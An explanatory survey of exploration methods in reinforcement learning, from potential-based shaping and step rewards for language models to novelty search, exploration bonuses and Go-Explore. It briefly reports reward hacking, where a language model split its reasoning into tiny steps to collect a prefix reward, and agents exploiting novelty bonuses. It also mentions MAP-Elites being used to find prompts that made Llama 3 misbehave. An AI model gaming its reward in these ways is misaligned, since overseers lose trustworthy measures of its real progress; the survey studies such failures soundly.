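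A potential-based bonus is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, where the potential is any function of the state. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change to the reward other than adding such a bonus or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The paper also traces some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that were not potential-based.

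However, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy any sooner. In the two-path example, suppose each state on the right-hand path has a potential of 5, and the start and all final states have a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent earns 5 for going right and loses 5 when the attempt ends, whether or not it succeeds, so going right still has an expected return of 0.625 under a random policy. A policy-gradient method that weights every action by the total reward of the episode makes the same updates as it would without shaping.

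Shaping can help agents that estimate the values of individual actions, because they receive the extra reward as soon as they step onto the path. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an agent makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with value estimates based on the potentials. The potentials therefore act as the designer's first guess at the values, which the agent corrects with experience.

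A perfect guess at the state values would make the two-path problem trivial. Under the best policy, the start and every state on the right-hand path are worth 10. If each had a potential of 10, going left would earn 1 − 10 = −9 and going right would earn 0. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. A poor guess can slow learning. If the potential in the maze were higher for states closer to the exit in a straight line, the agent would start out overvaluing the dead ends and would have to unlearn this.

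*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the scale of the extra rewards.

### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues rewarded a model for progress through a reference solution. Their method, progressive point matching, is closely related to potential-based shaping. The solution contains *n* results, the last of which is the answer, and φ(*s*) is the number of these results the model has reached so far. Each segment of an attempt earns the increase in φ, so the rewards for the whole attempt add up to the final value of φ.

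Counting results in this way could favour the wrong attempts. A model that derived nine of ten results but never found the answer would score higher than one that found the answer by another route. Fu and colleagues prevent this by counting a result as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it. A correct answer therefore earns all *n* points by any route. A policy can average *n* points only if it always finds the answer, so the best policies are the same as under a reward for the final answer alone.

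This argument requires a policy that always succeeds. Potential-based shaping cancels a failed attempt's extra reward at the end, but here the points still count. Suppose one policy solves a ten-point problem 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns eight points but never solves it. The first averages three points and the second eight. When no policy can solve a problem reliably, the one that earns the most points on average may not be the one that solves it most often.

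In return, the learning signal is much stronger. If the whole attempt receives its points as a single reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas it shrinks exponentially with a reward for the final answer alone. Crediting each segment with its own points is usually better still. The ratio then grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the parts are independent and stays roughly constant when each part depends on the one before. These results assume that the model has the same chance of solving each part once it has solved that part's prerequisites.

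Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of structure. One task was a series of independent puzzles, each solved by combining four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. The other was a chain of operations on a matrix, in which one mistake makes every later result wrong. A program could check every part of both tasks. Point matching did better than the final-answer reward on both, and its advantage grew with the number of parts.

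The synthetic maths problems had no such built-in checks. The researchers divided each attempt into four segments and used a Gemini model to judge which results the attempt had reached by the end of each segment. The table gives success rates after training, by the number of steps from the given information to the answer.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
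| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, crediting each segment did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer, but it did much better on the longer ones. Rewarding logical consistency did worse than the final-answer reward at every problem length, even though it also gives feedback on every segment. A model may make a series of valid statements without getting closer to the answer.

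Results on competition maths were mixed. After training on a set of real maths problems, the model solved 37.9% of HMMT 2025 problems, compared with 35.4% after training on final answers alone. It did slightly worse on AIME 2025, solving 53.5% compared with 56.0%.

Fu and colleagues also trained a model on very hard problems with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, then tested it with a limit of 16,000. The model trained with the lower limit did better. It never solved a problem in training, so its only rewards were for intermediate results. With the higher limit, the model learned to guess an answer early and stop, which the researchers suspect came from pressure to finish within the limit. If they are right, early guessing was like going left in the two-path example, because it brought a small reward immediately and kept the model from learning to reason for longer.

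Gemini models wrote the reference solutions for the competition-style training problems. Unless a program can check the intermediate results, the method also needs a reliable judge. Fu and colleagues tuned their judge's instructions so that its scores would reflect the model's actual chance of success from each point. The rank correlation between the scores and that chance was 0.856 (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.768 for standard instructions. Even with a perfect judge, the rewards can still mislead a model that takes a different route from the reference. The model gets no reward until it reaches the answer or a result that both routes share, so it may never learn a better route.

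### Rewarding the correct start of a failed attempt

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference solution. A small language model scores each step of a failed attempt, and the first step that scores below 0.8 is treated as the first error. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, as usual. If the answer is wrong, the steps before the first error earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. When successes are rare, the update makes the correct start more likely and the error less likely.

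One example asks for the limit of (*e*^*x* − cos *x* − *x*)/*x*² as *x* approaches 0, which is 1. In one attempt, the model differentiated the top and bottom twice and got the right answer. In another, it correctly wrote *e*^*x* and cos *x* as series but made a mistake in adding the terms, and answered 3/2. A reward for the final answer would discourage the whole second attempt, including its good approach. The prefix reward encourages the use of series and discourages only the steps from the mistake onwards.

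Failed attempts often start well. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step, and the correct start made up 34% of the steps on average. The model also continued from the correct starts of its failed attempts on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It reached the right answer at least once on eight problems that it had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. However, it made 32 continuations from each start, or up to 1,024 per problem, so the extra tries may explain some of these successes.

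Liu and colleagues prove that the prefix reward can speed up learning exponentially. Their theoretical task has *H* two-way choices and a single correct path, like the combination lock. The number of attempts needed grows at least as fast as 2^*H*/*H* with a reward for the final answer alone, but no faster than *H* log *H* with the prefix reward. The proof assumes that the judge always identifies the first wrong choice, like a lock that reveals how many buttons were correct.

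The measured gains were modest. Liu and colleagues trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with the final-answer reward. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, pass@128 was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher. The models could solve 17% to 37% of the benchmark problems before training, so the experiments did not test the very sparse rewards for which the theorem predicts an exponential gain. The way the judge's scores enter the reward clearly matters. An earlier method that mixed the average step score into the reward did worse than the final-answer reward for all three models.

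The first version of the prefix reward also had a loophole. The model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error and earned a reward. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct prefix, over a length equal to that of the problem statement.

On 1,700 failed solutions with known errors, the judge found the exact first error 63% of the time. It marked an earlier step in 25% of cases, a later step in 7% and no error in 5%. Marking the error too late is the most harmful mistake because it rewards faulty reasoning. If the judge marks the error too early or finds none, some correct steps go unrewarded, as they would with a final-answer reward.

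A more accurate judge would not remove all the deception, because a step can be correct without leading to the answer. The theorem defines the rewarded steps as those on the path to the answer, but the real judge only checks for mistakes. A model can therefore earn rewards for the first steps of an approach that is valid but never reaches the answer, much as the robot scores well for driving into a dead end.

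## Rewarding novelty instead of progress

A misleading reward cannot divert a search that rewards new behaviour and ignores progress towards the goal. Such a search can also start without any reward. Lehman and Stanley argued for abandoning objectives on this basis. Their argument assumes that the reward is absent or misleading somewhere along the route to the goal, and that new behaviours tend to include the stepping stones on that route. If both assumptions are true, a search for novelty can reach the goal sooner than a search for the goal.

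The combination lock and the deceptive maze satisfy the premise about the reward. The premise about stepping stones is harder to accept, because most new behaviour is useless. Lehman and Stanley answer that the environment limits how much useless behaviour there is. A two-legged robot learning to walk can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once a search has tried them, the robot has to stay on its feet for longer to do anything new. Many neural networks also produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks.

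### Novelty search

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm with the usual score replaced by a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what the candidate did. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used its final position. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours:

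$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here μ₁ to μ*ₖ* are the nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours. In the maze, the distance between two behaviours is the squared distance between the robots' final positions. With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 1 unit from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 1, and one that stops 10 units from each scores 100. The most novel robots become the parents of the next generation.

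Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive. Without the archive, the population could move back and forth between parts of the maze, because a place would count as new once every robot had left it. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop the search.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with two other versions of the same evolutionary algorithm, one that scored robots by their distance from the exit and one that chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot able to reach the exit.

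| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third as many as a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than chance.

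Novelty search also did better than rewarding distance at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance, and its best robot covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Over 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Rewarding distance can eliminate the beginnings of a walk, because a robot that falls a long way forwards scores higher than one that has begun to swing its legs but falls sooner.

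*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) tested four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones, and novelty search again beat the search for the exit. The paper's own method did slightly better than novelty search. It uses recent generations to predict where the population is heading and rewards robots that end up somewhere else, so a robot can earn a reward for returning to a place the population has left. Deceptive mazes remain a standard test for such methods, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them.

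### When novelty is too easy to find

The poor result in the maze with two walls removed shows that the premise about stepping stones depends on robots needing useful skills to reach new positions. Without those walls, a robot could leave the maze and drive off into empty space, where every new direction led to a new final position. It could earn a high novelty score without learning to steer around walls.

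Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, respond to the worry that novelty search will get lost in a vast space. They point out that the algorithm searches the space of behaviours, which usually has few dimensions by design, however many parameters the network has. This only partly answers the worry, because the search still got lost in the open maze, where two numbers described each behaviour.

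In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley expanded the description of the robot's behavior to 400 numbers by recording its position at 200 moments instead of one, and performance did not fall significantly. The number of dimensions seems to matter less than whether a candidate can keep doing new things without learning anything useful for the task.

The description can also leave out too much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different places can be equally far from the exit, so a robot on the true route could have the same description as one in a dead end. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid hurt performance much less. With only 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long but still did much better than searching for the exit.

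A good description therefore requires some knowledge of the task, though less than a list of waypoints would. Woolley and Stanley address the problem of large spaces by having people choose among the novel candidates.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. If one robot reaches a new spot slowly, a later robot that gets there quickly earns little reward. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for both variety and quality.

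The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. For a robot, performance might be speed and the features might be height and weight. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and each cell stores the best candidate found so far with those features. After filling some cells with random candidates, the algorithm repeats these steps:

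1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its candidate with a random change.
2. Measure the performance and features of the new candidate.
3. Store it if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.

A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so it survives even if it is much slower than a small one. Its descendants may be small and fast, and may work in a way that the search would not have found by improving only small robots.

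Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on a neural network that takes eight pixels as input and outputs whether both the left and the right half contain a target pattern. The features were connection cost, a measure based on the length of the network's connections, and how far the network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and found better networks for them. It also found a better single network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimized only for that. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the stored networks and found that the lines of descent often crossed distant parts of the map.

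That supports the idea that variety supplies stepping stones, but Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to repeat every experiment. They also did not explain why random sampling filled more cells than a version of novelty search in which candidates compete on performance with their nearest neighbours.

These algorithms are now called *quality diversity* algorithms. According to the overview page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used MAP-Elites to find prompts that made Llama 3 misbehave, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that has found new mathematical results. The main practical limit is the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

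### Splitting the objective instead

*Objectives Are All You Need* argues that a search can escape deception without measuring variety. Its method splits the reward into parts and chooses each parent by lexicase selection. This keeps the candidates that do best on one randomly chosen part, then the best of those on another, and so on until one remains.

One test was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before its first illegal move. This score is deceptive because a path that covers 63 squares may have little in common with a complete tour. The researchers divided the board into regions and scored each one separately. With 16 or 64 regions, their method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, which grouped the paths by their final square.

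In the deceptive maze, the robot earned a reward for each step closer to the exit, and the researchers totalled these rewards separately for each region. Evolution with the undivided reward never overcame the deception. All the other methods did, though MAP-Elites took longer. The evidence from this maze, with ten runs per method, is that measuring variety worked but splitting the objective was faster.

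Dividing the reward by region also gives the search some of the information in a behaviour description, since it favours robots that do well in different places. Dividing it by time is a cleaner test, because the parts depend only on when the robot earned each reward. In the deceptive maze, dividing by time worked about as well as dividing by region. In a version without deception, where the aim was to reach as many places as possible while saving energy, how the reward was divided mattered more. According to the paper, quality diversity methods generally explore better on such tasks.

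Splitting also requires a reward that has parts. It would not help with the combination lock, where every part would be zero until the lock opened.

### Bonuses for rarely visited states

Reinforcement learning agents usually keep the task's reward and add an *exploration bonus* to it. The agent then maximises *r* + *βb*, where *r* is the task's reward, *b* is the bonus and *β* sets the bonus's weight. The simplest version counts visits and pays

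$$b(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where *n*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has visited state *s*. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root is a natural choice because the error in an average of *n* noisy results also tends to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bonus is then roughly proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty.

In the two-path example, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0.625 on average until the agent learns the later choices. Suppose it has gone left 100 times and right four times, and *β* is 1. Counting only the bonus for the first state on each path, left is now worth 1.1 and right 1.125, so the agent has a reason to try the right path again. But after eight visits, the bonus for that state is too small to make up the difference, and eight random attempts have only a 40% chance of finding the reward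 of 10. With *β* at 4, the bonus stays large enough for over a hundred visits. The weight has to be high enough for the agent to learn something before the bonus fades, but a high weight also draws the agent away from rewards it could collect.

Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so in 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *pseudo-counts*, which extend counting to similar screens. A model learns to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens the agent has seen. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a screen and ρ′ the probability it would give after seeing that screen once more. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, they would satisfy ρ = *N*/*n* and ρ′ = (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the count for the screen and *n* the total. Solving for *N* gives

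$$N=\frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 4% to 4.95%, the pseudo-count is 4 and the bonus is 0.5. Seeing a familiar screen again barely changes the model, so that screen has a high pseudo-count. A new screen that resembles familiar ones can have a pseudo-count above zero. DQN with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached a best score of 6,600.

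### Bonuses for prediction errors

A neural network usually makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it has trained on, so its error can stand in for a visit count. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple way to use this, known as RND. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

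The numbers have no meaning, but the second network gets better at predicting them for familiar kinds of screen. To check this, the researchers trained it on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. However, the error is only a rough substitute for a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonuses more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution, which also lets researchers analyse how the bonus shrinks.

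Burda and colleagues included novelty bonuses from later games when estimating the agent's future reward. If dying cut off all future bonuses, the agent would have a reason to avoid a dangerous jump that might lead to a new room. The game's own rewards stopped counting at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore kept separate value estimates for the two kinds of reward.

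The agent found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge using only the bonus, without access to the score, and one run found 21. The table shows average scores for agents that also received the game's rewards. All of them used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, in games with sticky actions.

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
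| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. The best agents often found 22 rooms but rarely finished the level. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the last two keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them on easier doors.

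### The noisy-screen problem

The next-screen bonus did badly because some things remain unpredictable however often the agent sees them. The standard thought experiment is a television that shows random static. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next image can stay in front of it forever, because its predictions never improve. A coin the agent can keep tossing would have the same effect.

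In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions led an agent to seek novelty instead of progress. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent couldn't know whether its next move would take effect immediately, so it couldn't predict which room it would see. It learned to move back and forth across the boundary and scored 400 on average, far below the 2,497 that PPO achieved without any bonus.

RND removes this source of error because its target depends only on the current screen. Once the agent knows both rooms, it can predict the random network's output for either one, even if it can't predict which room will come next. A screen that kept showing completely new images could still produce prediction errors, because the second network would have to learn each one.

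Another remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts only a learned summary of the next screen. ICM trains the summary by using two successive screens to infer which action the agent took between them, so the summary tends to leave out anything the agent's actions don't affect. This should make the agent ignore a television unless its actions can change the channel.

Even RND can reward unproductive behaviour. Once the agent had collected the rewards it had learned to get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent kept receiving a bonus for these states because they are dangerous and hard to reach, so it had seen them less often than safe ones. Unlike potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward, at least until the bonus fades.

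### Novelty within a single episode

A novelty bonus that fades over the whole of training can also cause *detachment*, in which the agent uses up the bonuses along a route before it has learned to follow the route reliably. It then has no reason to return to the promising area at the route's end.

Never Give Up, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, adds a memory that starts empty in every episode. The agent summarises each state it visits, using a network trained in much the same way as ICM's, and compares the summary with its nearest neighbours in the memory before storing it. The bonus is high if the state differs from everything earlier in the episode. Crossing a familiar room therefore earns a bonus again in the next episode, but standing still doesn't. The agent multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that rises with the RND error, so states new to the whole of training earn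 more.

The agent also learns a family of policies, from one that ignores the bonus to others that give it considerable weight. This lets it keep exploring with some policies while using another to pursue the score. Its successor, Agent57, learns separate value estimates for the game's reward and the bonus, and adjusts during training how often it uses each policy.

Never Give Up averaged about 10,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 on Pitfall. It was the first agent to score above zero on Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-designed features. Agent57 averaged about 9,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,800 on Pitfall, and was the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games of a standard Atari set.

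These scores aren't directly comparable with RND's. Each test game began with a random pause but did not use sticky actions, so the game was deterministic after the pause. Never Give Up also trained on about 35 billion frames. Both agents learned from many games in parallel, so their Pitfall scores don't contradict Lintunen and Machado's observation about agents that learn from one continuous stream of play.

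### Do bonuses help on other games?

New exploration methods often came with a different learning algorithm or much more training, so it was hard to tell how much the exploration bonus contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, a much stronger successor to DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged the results of five runs. They first tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as other researchers had done, then tested them on 60 games.

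On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, far more than epsilon-greedy exploration did. RND had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts. On six other games with sparse rewards, the researchers saw no overall benefit from any of the bonuses. The table shows some of the average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM |
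|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 |

Some bonuses produced large gains on individual games, such as ICM on Private Eye, but across all 60 games the bonuses hurt about as much as they helped. Pseudo-counts nearly quadrupled the score on Seaquest and reduced it to almost zero on Robotank. Tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games instead of Montezuma's Revenge did not change the overall result. Training for a billion frames did not help on the games with sparse rewards, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Adding noise to the network's parameters, which involves no bonus, gave the most consistent improvement.

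How much a novelty bonus helps can depend on the learning algorithm. In the Atari game Venture, a PPO agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with the RND bonus, but a Rainbow agent did as well without RND as with it. Rainbow stores past experience and more often replays the parts it predicted badly. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this lets it learn from a rare success without a bonus to draw it back to the same place.

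The comparison is strong evidence against judging a bonus by Montezuma's Revenge alone. It is weaker evidence against bonuses that reset in each episode, because it did not include Never Give Up, which roughly doubled the performance of its base agent on the Atari games that are hardest to explore.

### Bonuses for varied answers from language models

A language model can produce endless new text, and nearly all of it is useless, like the empty space outside the open maze. Whether a novelty bonus helps a language model therefore depends heavily on what counts as new.

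Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos (2025) counted final answers, which makes counting practical again because a model usually gives only a limited number of different answers to a maths problem. One version of their bonus is larger for answers that the model has rarely given before, and another penalises repeated answers within a batch. Both improved accuracy on competition maths and reduced the loss of variety that training usually causes. The researchers also found that when training made the answers to solved problems less varied, the answers to unsolved problems became less varied too. A bonus could therefore help preserve variety even on problems where the model has not yet earned a reward.

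Counting answers doesn't work for stories, and it can't distinguish two solutions that reach the same result by different methods. Tianjian Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether two responses differ in substance. They multiplied the resulting measure of variety by a quality score, so a strange but worthless response earns almost nothing. Training with this reward improved both the quality and variety of creative writing, and it raised accuracy on competition maths whether the model had one attempt or many.

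Jens Tuyls and colleagues (2025) trained models with a bonus for novelty, which they measured from the model's internal activations. After training with this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. But the ordinary model could also solve these problems with enough samples, so the result doesn't show that the bonus can lead a model to solutions it would otherwise never find.

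## Archiving rare states and returning to them

A novelty bonus gives the agent a reason to visit unfamiliar states, but the agent still has to reach them. In a long game, the best places to explore from may be hundreds of actions from the start, and the policy that once reached them has usually changed. Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that the main obstacle to exploration is that agents forget how to reach promising states, or fail to get back because they keep experimenting on the way. Go-Explore, the algorithm they built to test this, stores the states it has reached in an archive and returns to one of them before exploring further.

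### Detachment

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising area the agent reached earlier. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It enters the west maze first, and a novelty bonus leads it about halfway through. Random actions then take it into the east maze, where none of the bonus has been used up, and it explores that maze to the end.

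The halfway point of the west maze was a *frontier*, a known state from which the agent could have reached unvisited ones. But the network has since trained on the east maze for a long time, and neural networks tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on. The bonus can't lead the agent back either. Suppose it is 1/√*n* for a square visited *n* times, and the agent has walked through the first half of the west maze 400 times. Each square there now gives a bonus of only 0.05. The first unvisited square would give a bonus of 1, but an agent that has forgotten the route will rarely reach it.

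Ecoffet and colleagues point out that letting the bonuses grow back over time may not solve the problem, because the agent could then keep abandoning one maze for the other.

### Derailment

*Derailment* means failing to return to a known state because exploratory actions take the agent off the path to it. Suppose an agent knows a 100-step path, a single wrong step ruins the attempt, and the agent takes a stray action 5% of the time. It completes the path with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

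If the agent took a stray action only 1% of the time, it would complete the path on 37% of its attempts. But it would explore just as little after reaching the end, with only an 18% chance of trying anything new over the next 20 steps. Many systems instead start with a high rate of random actions and lower it during training. This doesn't help with a distant state, because the agent can't reach it until the rate is low, and by then it has almost stopped exploring.

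A policy that samples its actions could in principle act almost deterministically in familiar states and randomly in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. An entropy bonus encourages randomness in every state, so it also makes returning to an archived state less reliable.

### The Go-Explore algorithm

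Go-Explore avoids this compromise by first returning to a stored state with as little exploration as possible, and then only exploring.

Because a game has far too many states to store, the algorithm groups similar ones into cells. In the Atari experiments without game-specific knowledge, a cell is a small, coarse greyscale copy of the screen, so screens that look alike at that resolution count as the same. For each cell, the archive stores one state, the trajectory that led to it, its score and a count of visits. It begins with only the starting state, and the search repeats these steps:

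1. Select a cell at random, with a preference for cells that the search has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell's stored state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there. In Atari, this means taking 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, along with its state and trajectory.
5. When the search reaches a known cell by a better trajectory, one with a higher score or fewer steps, replace the old entry.

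The repetition in step 3 makes the agent hold each action for more than a second of play on average, so it tends to travel across the screen instead of jittering on the spot.

The quickest way to return to a cell is a *reset*, in which the program saves the simulator's full internal state and later reloads it. In a deterministic environment, the agent can instead replay the stored actions, and *TopoExplore* allows either method. Lehman and colleagues found that the agent solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster with resets than with replay. In an environment with randomness, the agent can learn a goal-conditioned policy that takes it to the cell.

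The archive prevents detachment, because the search can still return to the west maze's halfway point however long it spends in the east maze. Resets rule out derailment. Deceptive rewards are also unlikely to mislead the search. The score helps decide which trajectory to keep for each cell, but in the basic version it doesn't affect which cell the search selects. An agent in Pitfall can therefore lose points on the way to a new screen and still explore from there.

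Keeping the best entry for each cell comes from MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites changes a stored candidate and runs it again from the beginning, whereas Go-Explore continues from where a stored trajectory ended. Go-Explore also resembles classical planning algorithms, which keep a list of reached states and expand them one by one. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, no such planner had worked on the hardest Atari games, partly because there are too many states to search exhaustively.

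The exploration phase uses no neural network. It produces a list of joystick moves rather than a policy, and the list works only if the game unfolds exactly as before, like the sequences that the Brute memorised. A second phase, called *robustification*, therefore trains a network on the best trajectories while sticky actions disturb the game. This phase uses the backward algorithm, which starts the network near the end of a trajectory and gradually moves the starting point back. The trained network chooses its actions from the screen, so it can recover from small disturbances.

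### Opening the combination lock with an archive

An agent that presses buttons at random needs about a million attempts, or 2.1 million presses, to open the 20-step lock. Suppose instead that the agent saves the lock's state to an archive after each correct press and can restore any saved state without using any presses. On each try, it picks a saved state uniformly at random and presses one button. Only a correct press at the deepest saved state adds a new state to the archive.

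When the archive holds *k* states, the agent picks the deepest one with probability 1/*k*, and half of its presses there are correct. The next step therefore takes 2*k* tries on average, and the whole lock takes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} 2k = 420$$

tries. If the agent always picked the deepest state, it would need two tries per step, or 40 in total. Doubling the lock to 40 steps raises these averages to only 1,640 and 80.

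Most of this gain on the lock comes from storing progress and returning to it, and resets add less. If the agent has to re-enter the known part of the code each time, the average rises from 420 presses to 3,080 when it picks states evenly, and from 40 to 420 when it always picks the deepest. Both averages are still far below 2.1 million.

In the two-path example, going right and then making four correct choices is like opening a five-step lock, which takes 30 tries on average with even selection. The reward of 1 for going left misleads a policy-gradient learner, but it does not affect which state this agent tries next.

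The lock is an easy case for two reasons. First, it has no dead ends, so the deepest state is always the best one to explore from. In a maze, a search that always chose the deepest state could get stuck in a blind alley. Second, the agent can tell the steps apart. If the display looked the same after every correct press, all the steps would fall into one cell and the archive would never record any progress.

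### Atari results without game-specific knowledge

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on 11 Atari games that were known to be hard to explore or on which earlier methods had scored below the average human. The table gives average scores for six of them. The trained policies and the earlier methods were tested with sticky actions, but the exploration scores come from fixed sequences of moves in a deterministic game.

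| Game | Average human | Best earlier method | Exploration phase | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policies beat the average human on all 11 games. They also beat the earlier methods on every game except Freeway, where they tied at the maximum score. On several games, the policy scored much higher than the trajectories it learned from. It could draw on ten trajectories, each from a separate exploration run, and reinforcement learning is better than random search at picking up small extra rewards.

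The zero for Pitfall covers only tests with sticky actions. Without them, Never Give Up and Agent57 had both scored higher than Go-Explore. Go-Explore did better than Agent57 on seven of the 11 games, even though sticky actions made its test harder. Its margin over the average human on Pitfall is small, and an earlier version had failed there. Lehman and colleagues reported that with coarse screens as cells, the search found 22 rooms but no treasure. They suspected that it mistook identical-looking rooms for one another.

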